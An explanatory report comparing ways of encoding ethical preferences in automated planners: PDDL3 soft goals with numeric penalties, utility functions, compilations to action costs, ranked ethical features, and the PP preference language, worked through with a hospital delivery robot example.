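# Expressing ethical preferences in automated planning: preference languages compared with numeric weights and ranks

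## What does it mean to give a planner an ethical preference?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Usually more than one sequence reaches it, and some may be morally worse than others because they frighten someone, deceive someone or put a patient at risk. The goal doesn't distinguish between them, so someone has to state the difference in a form the program can use.

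There are two broad ways to give a planner an ethical preference. One is to attach numbers (penalties, utilities or ranks of importance) to a plan's ethical features, which are its morally relevant properties. The other is to write the preference in a preference language, a formal language whose expressions define an ordering of plans. To compare the two, we first need to establish what a plan is, what it means to prefer one plan to another, and what makes one way of stating preferences better than another.

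### A robot with a delivery to make

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital robot that carries blood, mostly between storage areas and sometimes to surgeries. When a person blocks its way, the robot can ask the person to move and then wait, or it can sound a loud air-horn. Asking takes time. The horn annoys people, and near the operating theatre it is dangerous.

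A planner needs this story as a set of facts, each of which is either true or false at any moment. There are six:

- blocked: someone is in the robot's way
- theatre: the robot is near the operating theatre
- destination: the robot has arrived
- delayed: the robot has lost time
- annoyed: the robot has annoyed someone
- dangerous: the robot has done something dangerous

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, so six facts allow 2⁶ = 64 states. Once one of the last three facts becomes true, no action in the example makes it false again, so the final state records what the robot did on the way.

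Actions change states. In classical planning, the simplest and oldest form of the problem, an action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same.

| Action | Effects |
|---|---|
| ask | blocked becomes false; delayed becomes true |
| horn | blocked becomes false; annoyed becomes true; dangerous becomes true if theatre is true |
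| move | destination becomes true if blocked is false |

Grandi and colleagues write the conditions into an action's effects instead of using preconditions, so a blocked robot can perform the "move" action, but the action has no effect. Making "not blocked" a precondition of moving would have much the same result.

Two more ingredients complete the problem. The initial state is a full description of how things stand at the start. The goal is a partial description of how they should stand at the end. As Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, set it out, a planning task consists of exactly these parts: the facts, the initial state, the goal and the actions. One can picture the states as points and the actions as arrows between them, with the planner looking for a path. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where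 the goal holds. (Grandi and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any finite sequence of actions, and treat arrival as one of the things the robot desires.)

For the robot the goal is simply destination, and two plans matter: (ask, move) and (horn, move). Classical planning assumes complete knowledge of the initial state and actions with only one possible result, so each plan produces exactly one history, the whole sequence of states and actions that follows when the robot carries it out. If the robot starts out blocked and far from the theatre, the states run as follows:

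- (ask, move): {blocked}, then {delayed}, then {delayed, destination}
- (horn, move): {blocked}, then {annoyed}, then {annoyed, destination}

If it starts near the theatre, the fact *theatre* is true in every state of both histories. In the history with the horn, *dangerous* is also true in the last two states.

Both plans reach the goal in two steps, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan has no basis for choosing between them. Other plans also work, such as (ask, ask, move) and (ask, horn, move). Since the robot can ask any number of times, even this toy problem has infinitely many plans. In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) write that real-world problems normally have many plans and that the real difficulty is finding good ones. In their example, Claire wants to be at home and no longer hungry. She can cook, order in, or go out to a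 restaurant and come back, and she prefers some of these options to others.

Most planners read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task normally consists of a domain file, which describes the kinds of facts and the actions, and a problem file, which gives the initial state and the goal. For the robot, the domain file would contain the actions ask, horn and move, and the problem file would put a person in the corridor. One domain file can serve any number of problems. Basic PDDL can state a goal but has no way to rank the plans that reach it. Later versions made ranking possible by adding first numerical measures of plan quality and then goals that a plan may leave unmet.

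### Ruling plans out and putting them in order

The obvious way to make the robot behave well is to use hard constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. For example, the hard constraint "Never do anything dangerous" correctly rules out (horn, move) near the operating theatre and allows it elsewhere.

The robot might also have two more constraints, never to annoy anyone and never to arrive late. If someone is blocking the corridor and the robot can clear it only by causing either a delay or annoyance, no sequence of actions reaches the destination and meets both constraints. A planner that treats them as hard constraints will report that there is no plan, and the blood will not be delivered, which may well be worse than either a delay or an annoyed colleague.

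Grandi and colleagues call a situation like this, in which no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, a moral conflict, even when some of the values aren't moral ones. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a later paper by three of the same researchers (Grandi, Lorini and Parker), gives a starker example. A childcare robot holds one toy and faces two children. Each child should have at least one toy, and both should have the same number. Giving the toy to one child makes them unequal, while keeping it leaves them equal but without a toy.

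*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* argues briefly that a planner needs more than a list of constraints and a rule to drop as few as possible. Suppose an agent has two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and can respect only one. Dropping either leaves one value, so the two options look equally good whether one counts the surviving values or looks for sets of them that are as large as possible. The list doesn't include the information that killing is worse than leaving a door open, so someone has to supply an order of importance.

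A preference orders the available plans without removing any, so the planner can still return the least bad one when every plan violates something. Planning researchers have had a version of this for two decades in the soft goal, a condition that a plan should satisfy if possible but may violate. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed adding soft goals to PDDL to handle problems with many solutions and problems whose goals no single plan can achieve together. Each soft goal has a numeric penalty which, as Green describes it in *PDDL 3.0*, lowers the quality of a plan that misses the goal but does not make the plan invalid.

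A planner can use both hard constraints and preferences. A value belongs among the hard constraints if the designer would rather have no plan than one that violates it. In the robot's world, a ban on danger still leaves the robot a workable plan, because asking the person to move always works. If the person might refuse, the same ban could leave the robot stuck outside the theatre, and the designer would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

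### What an ordering of plans is

A ≽ B means that plan A is at least as good as plan B. A preference relation specifies for which pairs of plans this holds. Every plan must be at least as good as itself, and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C (transitivity). Each plan produces one history, so comparing plans amounts to comparing histories. *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences* therefore defines preference through formulas that are true or false of a pair of histories.

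Any two plans A and B then stand in one of four relations. If only A ≽ B holds, A is strictly better. If only B ≽ A holds, B is strictly better. If both hold, the plans are equally good, and if neither holds, they are incomparable. An order is complete when it leaves no pair incomparable, and partial when it may leave some. (Mathematicians would call both kinds preorders, because they allow ties.) Giving every plan a single number and preferring the higher one always produces a complete order, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

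Two plans can be incomparable without being tied. If (ask, move) and (horn, move) are equally good, then by transitivity any improvement to the first, such as the person stepping aside a little faster, must make it better than the second. If they are incomparable, a slightly shorter wait may not make the first plan better than the second. Someone who can't decide between a delay and an annoyed nurse, and still can't when the delay is five seconds shorter, is not treating the two as equal. The robot's model is too coarse to show this, because delayed is only true or false.

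Whether the preference order is complete or partial affects what a planner returns. The planner looks for a non-dominated plan, one to which no other plan is strictly preferred. Under a complete order, all non-dominated plans tie, and any of them will do. Under a partial order, several may be incomparable, so a person or a random draw has to choose between them. An engineer who needs the robot to act will see this as a gap in the specification. Grandi, Lorini and Parker argue that incomparability can be useful in ethical dilemmas, though they also define a comparison that counts satisfied values, under which any two histories are comparable. Both positions seem reasonable, and the choice probably depends on whether someone is available to decide between incomparable plans.

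Nothing in the formalism so far is specific to ethics. Claire's preference for spaghetti has the same logical form as an aversion to deceiving patients. Jedwabny and colleagues ask what technical difficulty distinguishes ethical planning from planning with preferences in general, if most approaches translate ethical constraints into utilities or preferences. They hypothesize that the difference is a critical need for explanation. This is plausible, since a surgeon whose blood delivery arrived late might well want to know why, while few people would ask why a planner chose pizza.

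### Three yardsticks

With only three actions, the robot has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of ten steps, too many to rank by hand, so any usable method has to describe the ordering of plans indirectly. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, list five things to look for in a preference language: expressive power, succinctness, low computational complexity, ease of elicitation, and closeness to the way people think. This report compares numbers and preference languages on expressive power, succinctness and ease of elicitation. It considers complexity alongside succinctness, because a short statement is of little use if no planner can act on it, and treats closeness to human thinking as part of elicitation, because it matters mainly by making elicitation easier.

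Expressiveness is the range of orderings over plans that a formalism can state. If a hospital's staff hold that two plans are incomparable, a formalism that produces only complete orders cannot capture their view. But as Chevaleyre and colleagues point out, expressive power has to be balanced against the other criteria, and the ideal might be a language that can state exactly the orderings of interest and no others.

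Conciseness, or succinctness, is how briefly a language can express an ordering. For a given class of orderings, one language is at least as succinct as another if every ordering in the class that can be written in the second can be translated into the first with at most polynomial growth in length. Doubling or squaring the length is acceptable, but exponential growth is not, because the text becomes too long to use after a modest number of features.

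A more expressive language can be less concise, as two languages for bidding at auctions show. In the OR language, a bidder names prices for bundles of goods, and the auctioneer adds up the prices of bundles that don't overlap. Someone who offers $5 for a and b together and $3 for c has therefore offered $8 for all three, and can't say that the full set is worth only $7. In the XOR language, the auctioneer uses only the highest applicable bid, so the bidder can name $7 for the full set. But suppose a bidder values every bundle at one dollar per item. With twenty items, this takes 20 lines in OR, one per item, and 1,048,575 lines in XOR, one per bundle.

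Elicitation means getting the weights, ranks or formulas from people. A formalism that can state every ordering concisely might still fail because the nurses, patients or regulators whose views it should represent can't answer the questions it requires. Setting a weight, for example, requires an answer to "How many annoyed visitors are as bad as one delayed delivery?" Whether people find that harder than answering "Which matters more?" or checking a logical formula is an empirical question, so ease of elicitation is a less exact criterion than expressiveness or conciseness.

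### Where ethical planning belongs

Research on these questions is part of computational machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into the source of ethical guidance, the method of reaching a decision, and the evaluation of the result. Following an older scheme, it sorts decision methods into top-down approaches that start from stated principles, bottom-up approaches that learn from examples of human judgement, and hybrids of the two.

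Both approaches compared here are top-down. The survey classes *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, which states values in a temporal logic and orders them by importance, as logic-based. It classes the work of Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel, who assign numerical values to actions and facts, as utility-based. Much of machine ethics judges one action at a time, but their paper *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* extended such judgements to whole plans. According to the survey, logic-based methods are more transparent, but someone must encode all the relevant information by hand, and complete working systems are rare, while utility-based methods are easier to turn into a prototype. The survey also notes that Lindner and his co-authors take their utility values as given and leave open where the numbers come from.

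Research on planning with preferences, which Baier and McIlraith (2008) reviewed in *Planning with Preferences*, developed with no particular interest in ethics, but ethical planning borrows heavily from it. For instance, in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, Jedwabny (2021) translated rules about ethical features into PDDL's soft goals. Ethical planning remains a small area. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) wrote that existing planning tools provide little support for ethics, and presented a prototype in which a language model drafts ethical rules and a person then grades the importance of each feature from 1 to 5.

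## How do numeric weights and ranks put ethics into a plan?

A designer can attach numbers to the conditions a plan should meet, the facts that hold when the plan ends, or the actions in the plan. PDDL directly supports numbers on conditions, so conditions are a good starting point.

### Soft goals with penalties

In PDDL3, the version of the language that added soft goals, the designer names each soft goal and writes a metric, a formula for scoring plans. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, defined the expression *is-violated*, which counts the soft goals with a given name that a plan leaves unmet. The metric multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total.

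Here are a goal and a metric for the hospital robot, with weights made up for the purpose:

```
(:goal (and (destination)
            (preference on-time   (not (delayed)))
            (preference courteous (not (annoyed)))
            (preference safe      (not (dangerous)))))

(:metric minimize (+ (*  3 (is-violated on-time))
                     (*  2 (is-violated courteous))
                     (* 10 (is-violated safe))))
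```

Reaching the destination remains a hard goal. A delay costs 3, annoyance costs 2 and danger costs 10. The robot's two main plans then score as follows:

| Plan | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| (ask, move) | 3 | 3 |
| (horn, move) | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

So the robot sounds the horn in an ordinary corridor and asks politely outside the theatre. The designer didn't have to write a separate rule for each place, because adding up the weights produces both choices. Only the ratios between the three weights affect the choices, so multiplying every weight by seven would change nothing. Here a delay counts one and a half times as much as annoyance, and danger counts five times as much as annoyance.

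A small change in the wording of a soft goal can matter as much as its weight. Gerevini and Long give the example of a group of tourists who should all see Paris. If the designer writes one soft goal, "every tourist visits Paris", the planner counts one violation whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If the designer writes "for every tourist, a soft goal that this tourist visits Paris", the planner counts one violation for each tourist who misses it. Suppose the robot's model kept track of each person separately. Under the first wording, a horn blast that annoys a whole waiting room would still cost 2. Under the second, it would cost 2 per person, and two people in the corridor would be enough to make the robot switch to asking. Someone has to decide whether annoying a crowd is one wrong or many, and in PDDL3 the order of two keywords expresses that decision.

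The count also doesn't measure the degree of a violation. The plans (ask, move) and (ask, ask, ask, move) both have a cost of 3, although a robot following the second plan presumably arrives later. Gerevini and Long list degrees of violation, such as how long a condition fails to hold, among the possible extensions of the language.

Soft goals in PDDL3 can concern the whole history as well as the final state. It has operators such as *always*, *sometime*, *at-most-once* and *sometime-after*, so if the robot could apologise, a designer could ask for an apology at some point after any annoyance. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Jackson and others that encodes moral norms as PDDL3 constraints. Gerevini and Long did not allow designers to nest one temporal operator inside another,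 partly to make planners easier to build for the teams in the 2006 competition. Even so, the conditions look a lot like the formulas of a preference language. PDDL3 counts as a numeric method because its metric then reduces the list of met and unmet conditions to one sum.

That sum gets harder to control once it includes measured quantities. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, someone has three jobs to finish and would also like a coffee break, preferably a sociable one, and time to review a paper. Each hour adds a penalty of 5. Missing the sociable break adds 4, taking no break adds 2, and leaving the paper unreviewed adds 1.

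| Plan | Total with time in hours | Total with time in days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, no break, no review | 20 + 7 = 27 | about 7.8 |
| 6 hours, solitary break, review | 30 + 4 = 34 | about 5.3 |
| 8 hours, sociable break, review | 40 + 0 = 40 | about 1.7 |

The middle column is theirs, and it ranks the shortest plan best. The last column uses the same weights but measures time in days, which reverses the order. An ethical metric that combines minutes of delay with yes-or-no features like deception needs an exchange rate between them, and it is easy to set one without noticing.

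Absolute priorities can also be hard to express with weights. Gerevini and Long point out that a condition that should always take priority over fuel or time needs a weight higher than the most a plan could consume, and that there may be no way to find out that maximum.

Gerevini and Long considered a qualitative method, which would have ordered soft goals by priority without weights, but left it for later. They chose numbers "following careful deliberations". One advantage they mention is that numbers rank plans unambiguously, which a competition needs. That is a weaker reason to use numbers in a hospital whose staff can't say which of two plans is better.

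### Utilities on facts and actions

Lindner and colleagues attach numbers more widely. Their utility function u assigns a real number to every action the agent can take and to every fact. A negative number marks something as morally bad, zero as indifferent, and a positive number as good. When they judge a plan by its consequences, they add up the utilities of all the facts that hold in its final state s:

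u(s) = Σ u(f), for every fact f that is true in s

The robot makes the same choices as it does under the PDDL3 metric if u(delayed) = −3, u(annoyed) = −2, u(dangerous) = −10 and everything else is zero, because maximising this utility is the same as minimising the penalties.

Lindner and colleagues apply the function to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever and diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The five people's survival is worth 5 and their death −5, and the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever yields 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing yields −5 + 1 = −4.

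They also model the footbridge version, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. The totals are again 4 and −4, although they note that many people judge the two cases very differently. They give the act of pushing a utility of −1, but the sum covers only facts in the final state, so the −1 does not affect it. They use the −1 in a separate principle that rejects any plan containing a bad action.

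Checking only the final state can also miss earlier harm, such as when a robot frightens a child and then calms her down. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the person who writes the model to add facts that record the relevant events and stay true until the end. The hospital robot's model already does this, since *annoyed* stays true once it becomes true.

In *Weighted Programs and Ethical Planning*, Majer and Sedlár propose checking for damage after every step instead. They treat a plan as one run of a program and insert an "ethical test" after each instruction. If a statement describing some form of damage is true at that point, the test adds the statement's weight to a running total, and the best run has the lowest total. This suits harms that last, because six steps of a patient's pain add three times as much to the total as two steps.

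Summing weights after every step doesn't suit facts that serve as a permanent record. In the robot's model, *annoyed* would add 2 after every later step, so annoying someone at the start of a long corridor would add far more to the total than annoying someone at the end. A designer therefore has to choose the facts and the summing method together. If weights are summed only in the final state, the facts should be permanent records. If they are summed after every step, the facts should hold only as long as the harm does.

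Designers also choose whether to score the whole plan or one action at a time. In slides, Jedwabny and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has to take its passengers to a hospital. The side road is slow, and the highway is fast but has a toll where the car must present an ID. The car gets a fine if it presents its own ID, and pays nothing but has lied if it presents a false one. Arriving is worth 10, using the highway 5, a fine −6 and a lie −2.

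| Route | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Side road | 10 |
| Highway with the car's own ID | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 |
| Highway with a false ID | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 |

With these numbers, the car should lie. The slides add a norm that prohibits lying, which rules out the false ID and makes the side road the best option. A designer could get the same result without a norm by giving lying a penalty of more than 5, but that threshold depends on the highway being worth 5 and the fine being weighted at 6. If someone later raises both numbers, perhaps because a passenger is seriously ill and the toll operator has become stricter, the car may start lying again, whereas the norm would still prohibit it.

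The program in the slides applies these utilities to single actions, permitting an action only if no other available action has effects with a higher total. At the house, driving to the side road and driving to the toll both have a utility of zero, so the program permits both, and the car may end up at a toll where it can only lie or take the fine. Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a rule that judges each action separately forbids one that temporarily lowers utility, even though a much larger gain depends on it. A planner avoids both problems by scoring the whole plan.

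Jedwabny and colleagues' definition of consequentialist planning starts from a total order on sets of facts. They use utilities throughout the example because a utility function is one practical way to produce such an order. The car can be in five places and has four yes-or-no facts, so a planner's designer can set four numbers instead of ordering 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states by hand.

### Turning penalties into action costs

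Many planners can minimise the total cost of a plan's actions but have no built-in support for soft goals. The simplest way to use them would be to attach the penalties to actions, say 3 for asking and 2 for the horn. A robot that sounds the horn twice would then be penalised 4, even though *annoyed* becomes true only once. The danger is a bigger problem because it depends on where the robot is, so any single penalty for the horn is too high in the corridor or too low outside the theatre.

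Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, solve this with a compilation, an automatic translation of one planning problem into another. The translated problem has only hard goals and action costs, and it works like this:

1. The translation adds two modes, *normal* and *end*. The problem starts in normal mode, and the original actions work only there.
2. A new action called *end*, which costs nothing, switches to end mode. No action switches back.
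3. For each soft goal p, the translation adds a new hard goal p′. The planner can reach p′ only in end mode, and in one of two ways. The action *collect(p)* is free but requires that p is true. The action *forgo(p)* requires that p is false, and it costs the weight of p.

After the real plan ends, the planner must add exactly one collect or forgo action for each soft goal. Outside the operating theatre, the robot's polite plan becomes (ask, move, end, forgo(on-time), collect(courteous), collect(safe)), which costs 3. The plan with the horn becomes (horn, move, end, collect(on-time), forgo(courteous), forgo(safe)), which costs 12. These totals are the same as before, but an ordinary planner can now find them by adding up action costs.

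Keyder and Geffner prove that the translation always preserves the order of plans. They define the utility of a plan as the weights of the soft goals it meets, minus the cost of its actions. The translated plan costs as much as the original actions plus the weights of the soft goals that the plan misses. If W is the sum of all the weights, then:

cost of the translated plan = W − utility of the original plan

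W is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest utility is also the one with the lowest cost. For the robot, W = 3 + 2 + 10 = 15. The polite plan meets soft goals worth 12, so the soft goals it misses are worth 15 − 12 = 3.

The same method handles things to avoid. A penalty of 10 for danger becomes a reward of 10 for the absence of danger, and the planner adds 10 to a plan's cost if the plan forgoes that reward. Action costs in this framework can't be negative, so the planner can't subtract from a plan's cost for a good deed and instead adds to it when the deed is left out.

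The planner could settle its soft goals in any order and reach the same result. Three soft goals have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Keyder and Geffner impose a fixed order so that the planner doesn't waste time on the others.

Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The competition's winner among planners with built-in support for soft goals solved 71 of 180 problems optimally, while the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the translated versions. In a second test, which didn't require optimal plans, an ordinary planner found the best plan, or tied for it, in 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best planner with built-in support. In an earlier comparison by other researchers, built-in support had come out ahead. Keyder and Geffner attributed that result to an uninformative heuristic in the cost-based planner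 and to the missing fixed order, which seems plausible given the large gap in their own test.

Keyder and Geffner's translation adds only two actions per soft goal, plus *end*, but some translations add far more. PDDL3 also allows soft conditions on individual actions, for example that the robot should preferably switch on its warning light before it moves. The translation in *YochanPS*, which describes a planner of that name, replaces each such action with one copy for every combination of its soft conditions, so an action with ten soft conditions becomes 1,024 actions.

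Keyder and Geffner's approach handles soft goals about the final state. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extends it to soft conditions on the whole sequence of states, so an ordinary planner can also handle a preference like "never frighten a patient on the way".

Krarup and colleagues use a more laborious method to handle utilities with an ordinary planner. Their algorithm takes the combination of facts with the highest total utility, makes it the goal and runs the planner. If there is no plan, the algorithm moves on to the next best combination. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, so in the worst case the planner runs over a million times. If the best combination that the agent can reach doesn't include the original goal, the algorithm reports that no plan is permissible, whereas Keyder and Geffner's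 translation always treats the original goal as fixed.

One can also use a logic solver instead of a planner by encoding "a plan of at most k steps" as a long true-or-false formula. Hard clauses describe how the actions work, and weighted soft clauses represent the soft goals. A weighted MaxSAT solver satisfies all the hard clauses while minimizing the total weight of the soft clauses it violates. Its answer is the best plan within the step limit, but a longer plan may be better. For example, if the robot could avoid both delay and annoyance by taking a five-step detour, a solver limited to two steps would not find it.

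### Ethical rules and ranked features

All of these methods need someone to commit to ratios, whereas a rank requires only the order.

In 2021, Jedwabny, Pierre Bisquert and Madalina Croitoru proposed a framework built on preferences among ethical features. According to Jedwabny, existing planning technology had no simple and direct way to support such features. The framework uses ethical rules, which connect what happens in a plan to the ethical features that make it better or worse. Jedwabny's 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Montpellier, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning*, introduced PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing these features and rules.

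The prototype by Zhong and colleagues shows the approach in use. Each rule comes with one or more features, and each feature has a sign. Dishonesty, for instance, is a negative feature. The user then gives every feature a significance level from 1 to 5. Written in this style, with 5 as the most important level, the hospital robot's ethics might look like this:

| If this happens in the plan | the plan has this feature | Sign | Rank |
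|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sounds the horn near the theatre | endangering patients | negative | 5 |
| The robot asks someone to move and waits | delaying a delivery | negative | 2 |
| The robot sounds the horn anywhere | annoying people | negative | 1 |
| The robot asks before it passes | showing respect | positive | 1 |

The first three columns describe what counts as dangerous or disrespectful, and the last shows how much that matters. People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the other. For example, two nurses might both rank danger at 5 but disagree about whether a horn in the next corridor is dangerous. In that case, only the rule has to change.

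Rules can also depend on the circumstances. Zhong and colleagues use the example of an autonomous car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. The shortcut may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a doctor, but on a leisure trip it may be better to follow the ordinary traffic rules. Two rules can distinguish these trips if one applies only in an emergency, whereas a fixed penalty for the shortcut is the same for both. PDDL3 could express this too, with a soft goal such as "never take the shortcut unless there is an emergency", but the designer would have to write that condition into each soft goal by hand.

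Jedwabny also presents the rules as a way to capture several ethical theories and combine their strengths. The earlier slides handle two theories separately, with a utility function for consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and a list of norms for deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions. Each norm specifies whether it is an obligation or a prohibition and which facts it applies to.

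Ethical rules can cover both acts and results in the same format. A rule that connects presenting a false ID to deception is about an act, and a rule that connects being fined to financial loss is about a result. A designer who wants a car to follow deontological ethics would write the first kind of rule, and a consequentialist designer would write the second. A designer committed to neither theory could use both kinds and rank deception above financial loss.

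A drawback of treating deception as a high-ranking feature is that it makes a plan worse but doesn't rule it out, which some deontologists would say is already too permissive. In the slides, by contrast, a plan either keeps or breaks the norm against lying.

Jedwabny and his co-authors compiled their rules into soft goals. The later pipeline of Zhong and colleagues takes its compilation method from the thesis but produces PDDL with action costs. A standard planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a plan, and the user sees it next to the plan the same planner finds without the ethical rules.

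If these compilations can use soft goals with a metric to reproduce every ordering that a set of rules produces, then PDDL3 could already express every preference that the rules can. The rules' advantage is convenience, which fits the original complaint about the lack of a *simple and direct* way to support ethics. An argument for ranked rules over other formalisms therefore has to rest mainly on how easy they are to write and read.

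### When a rank becomes a weight

A rank is ordinal as long as the planner uses it only to determine which of two features matters more, but it becomes a weight once the planner adds it to another number.

Ranked principles can guide planning without being converted to numeric weights. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a system published in 2016 by Dennis and others, in which an ethical principle is a set of logical formulas and an ethical policy puts the formulas in a total order. The agent uses this order when selecting a plan. Model checking, an exhaustive automatic test of a program's behaviour, then verifies that the agent respects the order.

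Such a policy can decide between plans by counting violations, starting with the gravest principle. Suppose the robot's order is danger, then delay, then annoyance. A plan with one dangerous act loses to a plan with none, even if the second plan annoys ten people. If both plans have the same number of dangerous acts, the one with fewer delays wins, and if those are also equal, the one that annoys fewer people wins. The procedure only compares counts of violations of the same principle, so no one has to say how many annoyed people are as bad as one delay. Counting treats all violations of a principle as equally serious, so if the difference between a five-minute delay and an hour's delay matters, they have to fall under different principles.

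A planner that minimises action costs can't work like this directly, because it only adds costs. Someone has to turn each rank into a number first, and the ranks don't determine which number. For example, on the scale from 1 to 5, plan A might have one bad feature of rank 5, while plan B has six different bad features of rank 1.

| How the planner uses the ranks | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
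| Compares rank 5 first | 1 violation | 0 violations | B |
| Adds up the ranks themselves | 5 | 6 | A |
| Adds up 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 per feature | 10,000 | 6 | B |

All three rows keep the order of importance, since a single rank-5 feature always counts for more than a single rank-1 feature, but the better plan is not the same in every row. The steep weights in the last row give the same result as the ordinal comparison here, but whether they always do depends on how many lesser features a plan can have.

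Positive features raise a similar difficulty. In a sum, a good feature of rank 3 exactly offsets a bad one of the same rank, whether or not anyone intended it to. An ordinal method needs an explicit rule for such cases, such as comparing plans on all their bad features before any good ones. Writing the rule takes more work, but it lets the designer see the decision and argue about it.

The cost of repeated wrongs also depends on the compilation, which a rank of 4 for deception does not specify. If the feature becomes a soft goal of the kind that Keyder and Geffner translate, three lies add the same cost as one, whereas if the cost is attached to the action of lying, three lies add three times as much.

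In the pipeline of Zhong and colleagues, the significance levels are converted into weights, in the form of action costs, before Fast Downward starts searching. The user can inspect the PDDL-Ethical code before this happens, but enters only a level between 1 and 5 in the interface. Someone who gives deception a 5 and delay a 1 therefore also helps to set how many lesser wrongs count as much as one deception, but can't work out that number from the levels alone.

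## How do general preference languages describe better and worse plans?

A formula in a preference language specifies how its parts combine, which a list of significance levels does not. Researchers developed the languages below using examples about travel and dinner, but the languages apply just as well to a robot that carries blood.

### The three layers of PP

Son and Pontelli, in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, define a language called PP. Its bottom layer consists of basic desires, formulas that a history either satisfies or fails. Designers build them with *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *not* (¬) from these parts:

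- A fact by itself describes the first state of the history.
- occ(a) means that the first action is a.
- goal(f) means that f holds in the final state.
- The temporal operators *next*, *always*, *eventually* and *until* apply a formula to later points in the history.

It is easy to forget that a bare fact describes only the start. If nobody is annoyed when the robot sets off, its history satisfies ¬annoyed however often it sounds the horn. The designer needs always(¬annoyed) instead. Three basic desires for the hospital robot might be:

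```
safe      = always(¬(theatre ∧ occ(horn)))
prompt    = always(¬delayed)
courteous = always(¬annoyed)
```

The formula for *safe* directly describes the forbidden combination of place and action, without using the fact *dangerous*, so the person who writes the robot's model no longer has to add a permanent record of danger. A soft goal in PDDL3 can't do this because PDDL3 doesn't support preferences about which actions occur, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out.

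Designers can also nest operators, but a nested formula can require more than they intend. The formula until(¬occ(horn), occ(ask)) means that the robot doesn't sound the horn before it has asked. But *until* also requires the robot to ask eventually, so a robot that finds the corridor empty and drives straight through doesn't satisfy the formula. To allow this, the designer has to add "or never sounds the horn".

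A single desire sorts histories into two classes, those that satisfy it and those that don't. PP's middle layer, the atomic preferences, puts several desires in order of importance:

```
safe ◁ prompt ◁ courteous
```

Two histories are compared by the first desire in the list that only one of them satisfies, and the history that satisfies it is better. This comparison is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. In an ordinary corridor, (horn, move) and (ask, move) are both safe but only the first is prompt, so the robot sounds the horn. Outside the theatre, only (ask, move) is safe, so it is better whether or not it is prompt. Each place in the list holds a single desire, whereas a value base has a set of formulas at each level.

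PP has no special notation for conditions, but ordinary logic can supply it. Suppose the robot's model has a fact *urgent* that no action changes. The preference "if the delivery is urgent, prefer speed to courtesy, and otherwise the reverse" then becomes:

```
safe ◁ (¬urgent ∨ prompt) ◁ courteous ◁ prompt
```

When the delivery is urgent, the second desire reduces to *prompt*, so *prompt* takes priority over *courteous*. When it isn't urgent, every history satisfies the second desire, so histories are compared on courtesy first, and promptness only breaks ties. Outside the theatre, the robot always asks politely. In the corridor, it sounds the horn if it is carrying blood to a surgery and asks politely if it is restocking a cupboard.

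The top layer, general preferences, combines whole orderings:

- Under Ψ₁ & Ψ₂, a history is better only if it is better on both parts.
- Under Ψ₁ | Ψ₂, it is better if it is better on at least one part and either better or equally good on the other.
- !Ψ reverses an ordering.
- Ψ₁ ◁ Ψ₂ consults the second ordering only when the first one ties.

If the designer doesn't want to rank promptness against courtesy, (ask, move) and (horn, move) are incomparable in the corridor under both & and |. The operators differ on a third plan, (ask, horn, move), which delays the delivery and annoys someone. Under |, this plan is worse than (ask, move), because both are late but only it is rude. Under &, it isn't worse than either of the others, because neither is both more prompt and more courteous. It is therefore non-dominated, so a planner could correctly return it. That seems a poor reading of "prompt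 and courteous", and a designer who wants to leave two values unranked should use |.

To find a best plan, Son and Pontelli convert the preference into weights. In a list of k desires, the desire in place r gets the weight 2^(k−r), so *safe*, *prompt* and *courteous* get 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, so ranking plans by the total weight of the desires they satisfy reproduces the lexicographic order. The penalties of 10, 3 and 2 in the robot's PDDL3 metric have the same property and produce the same order.

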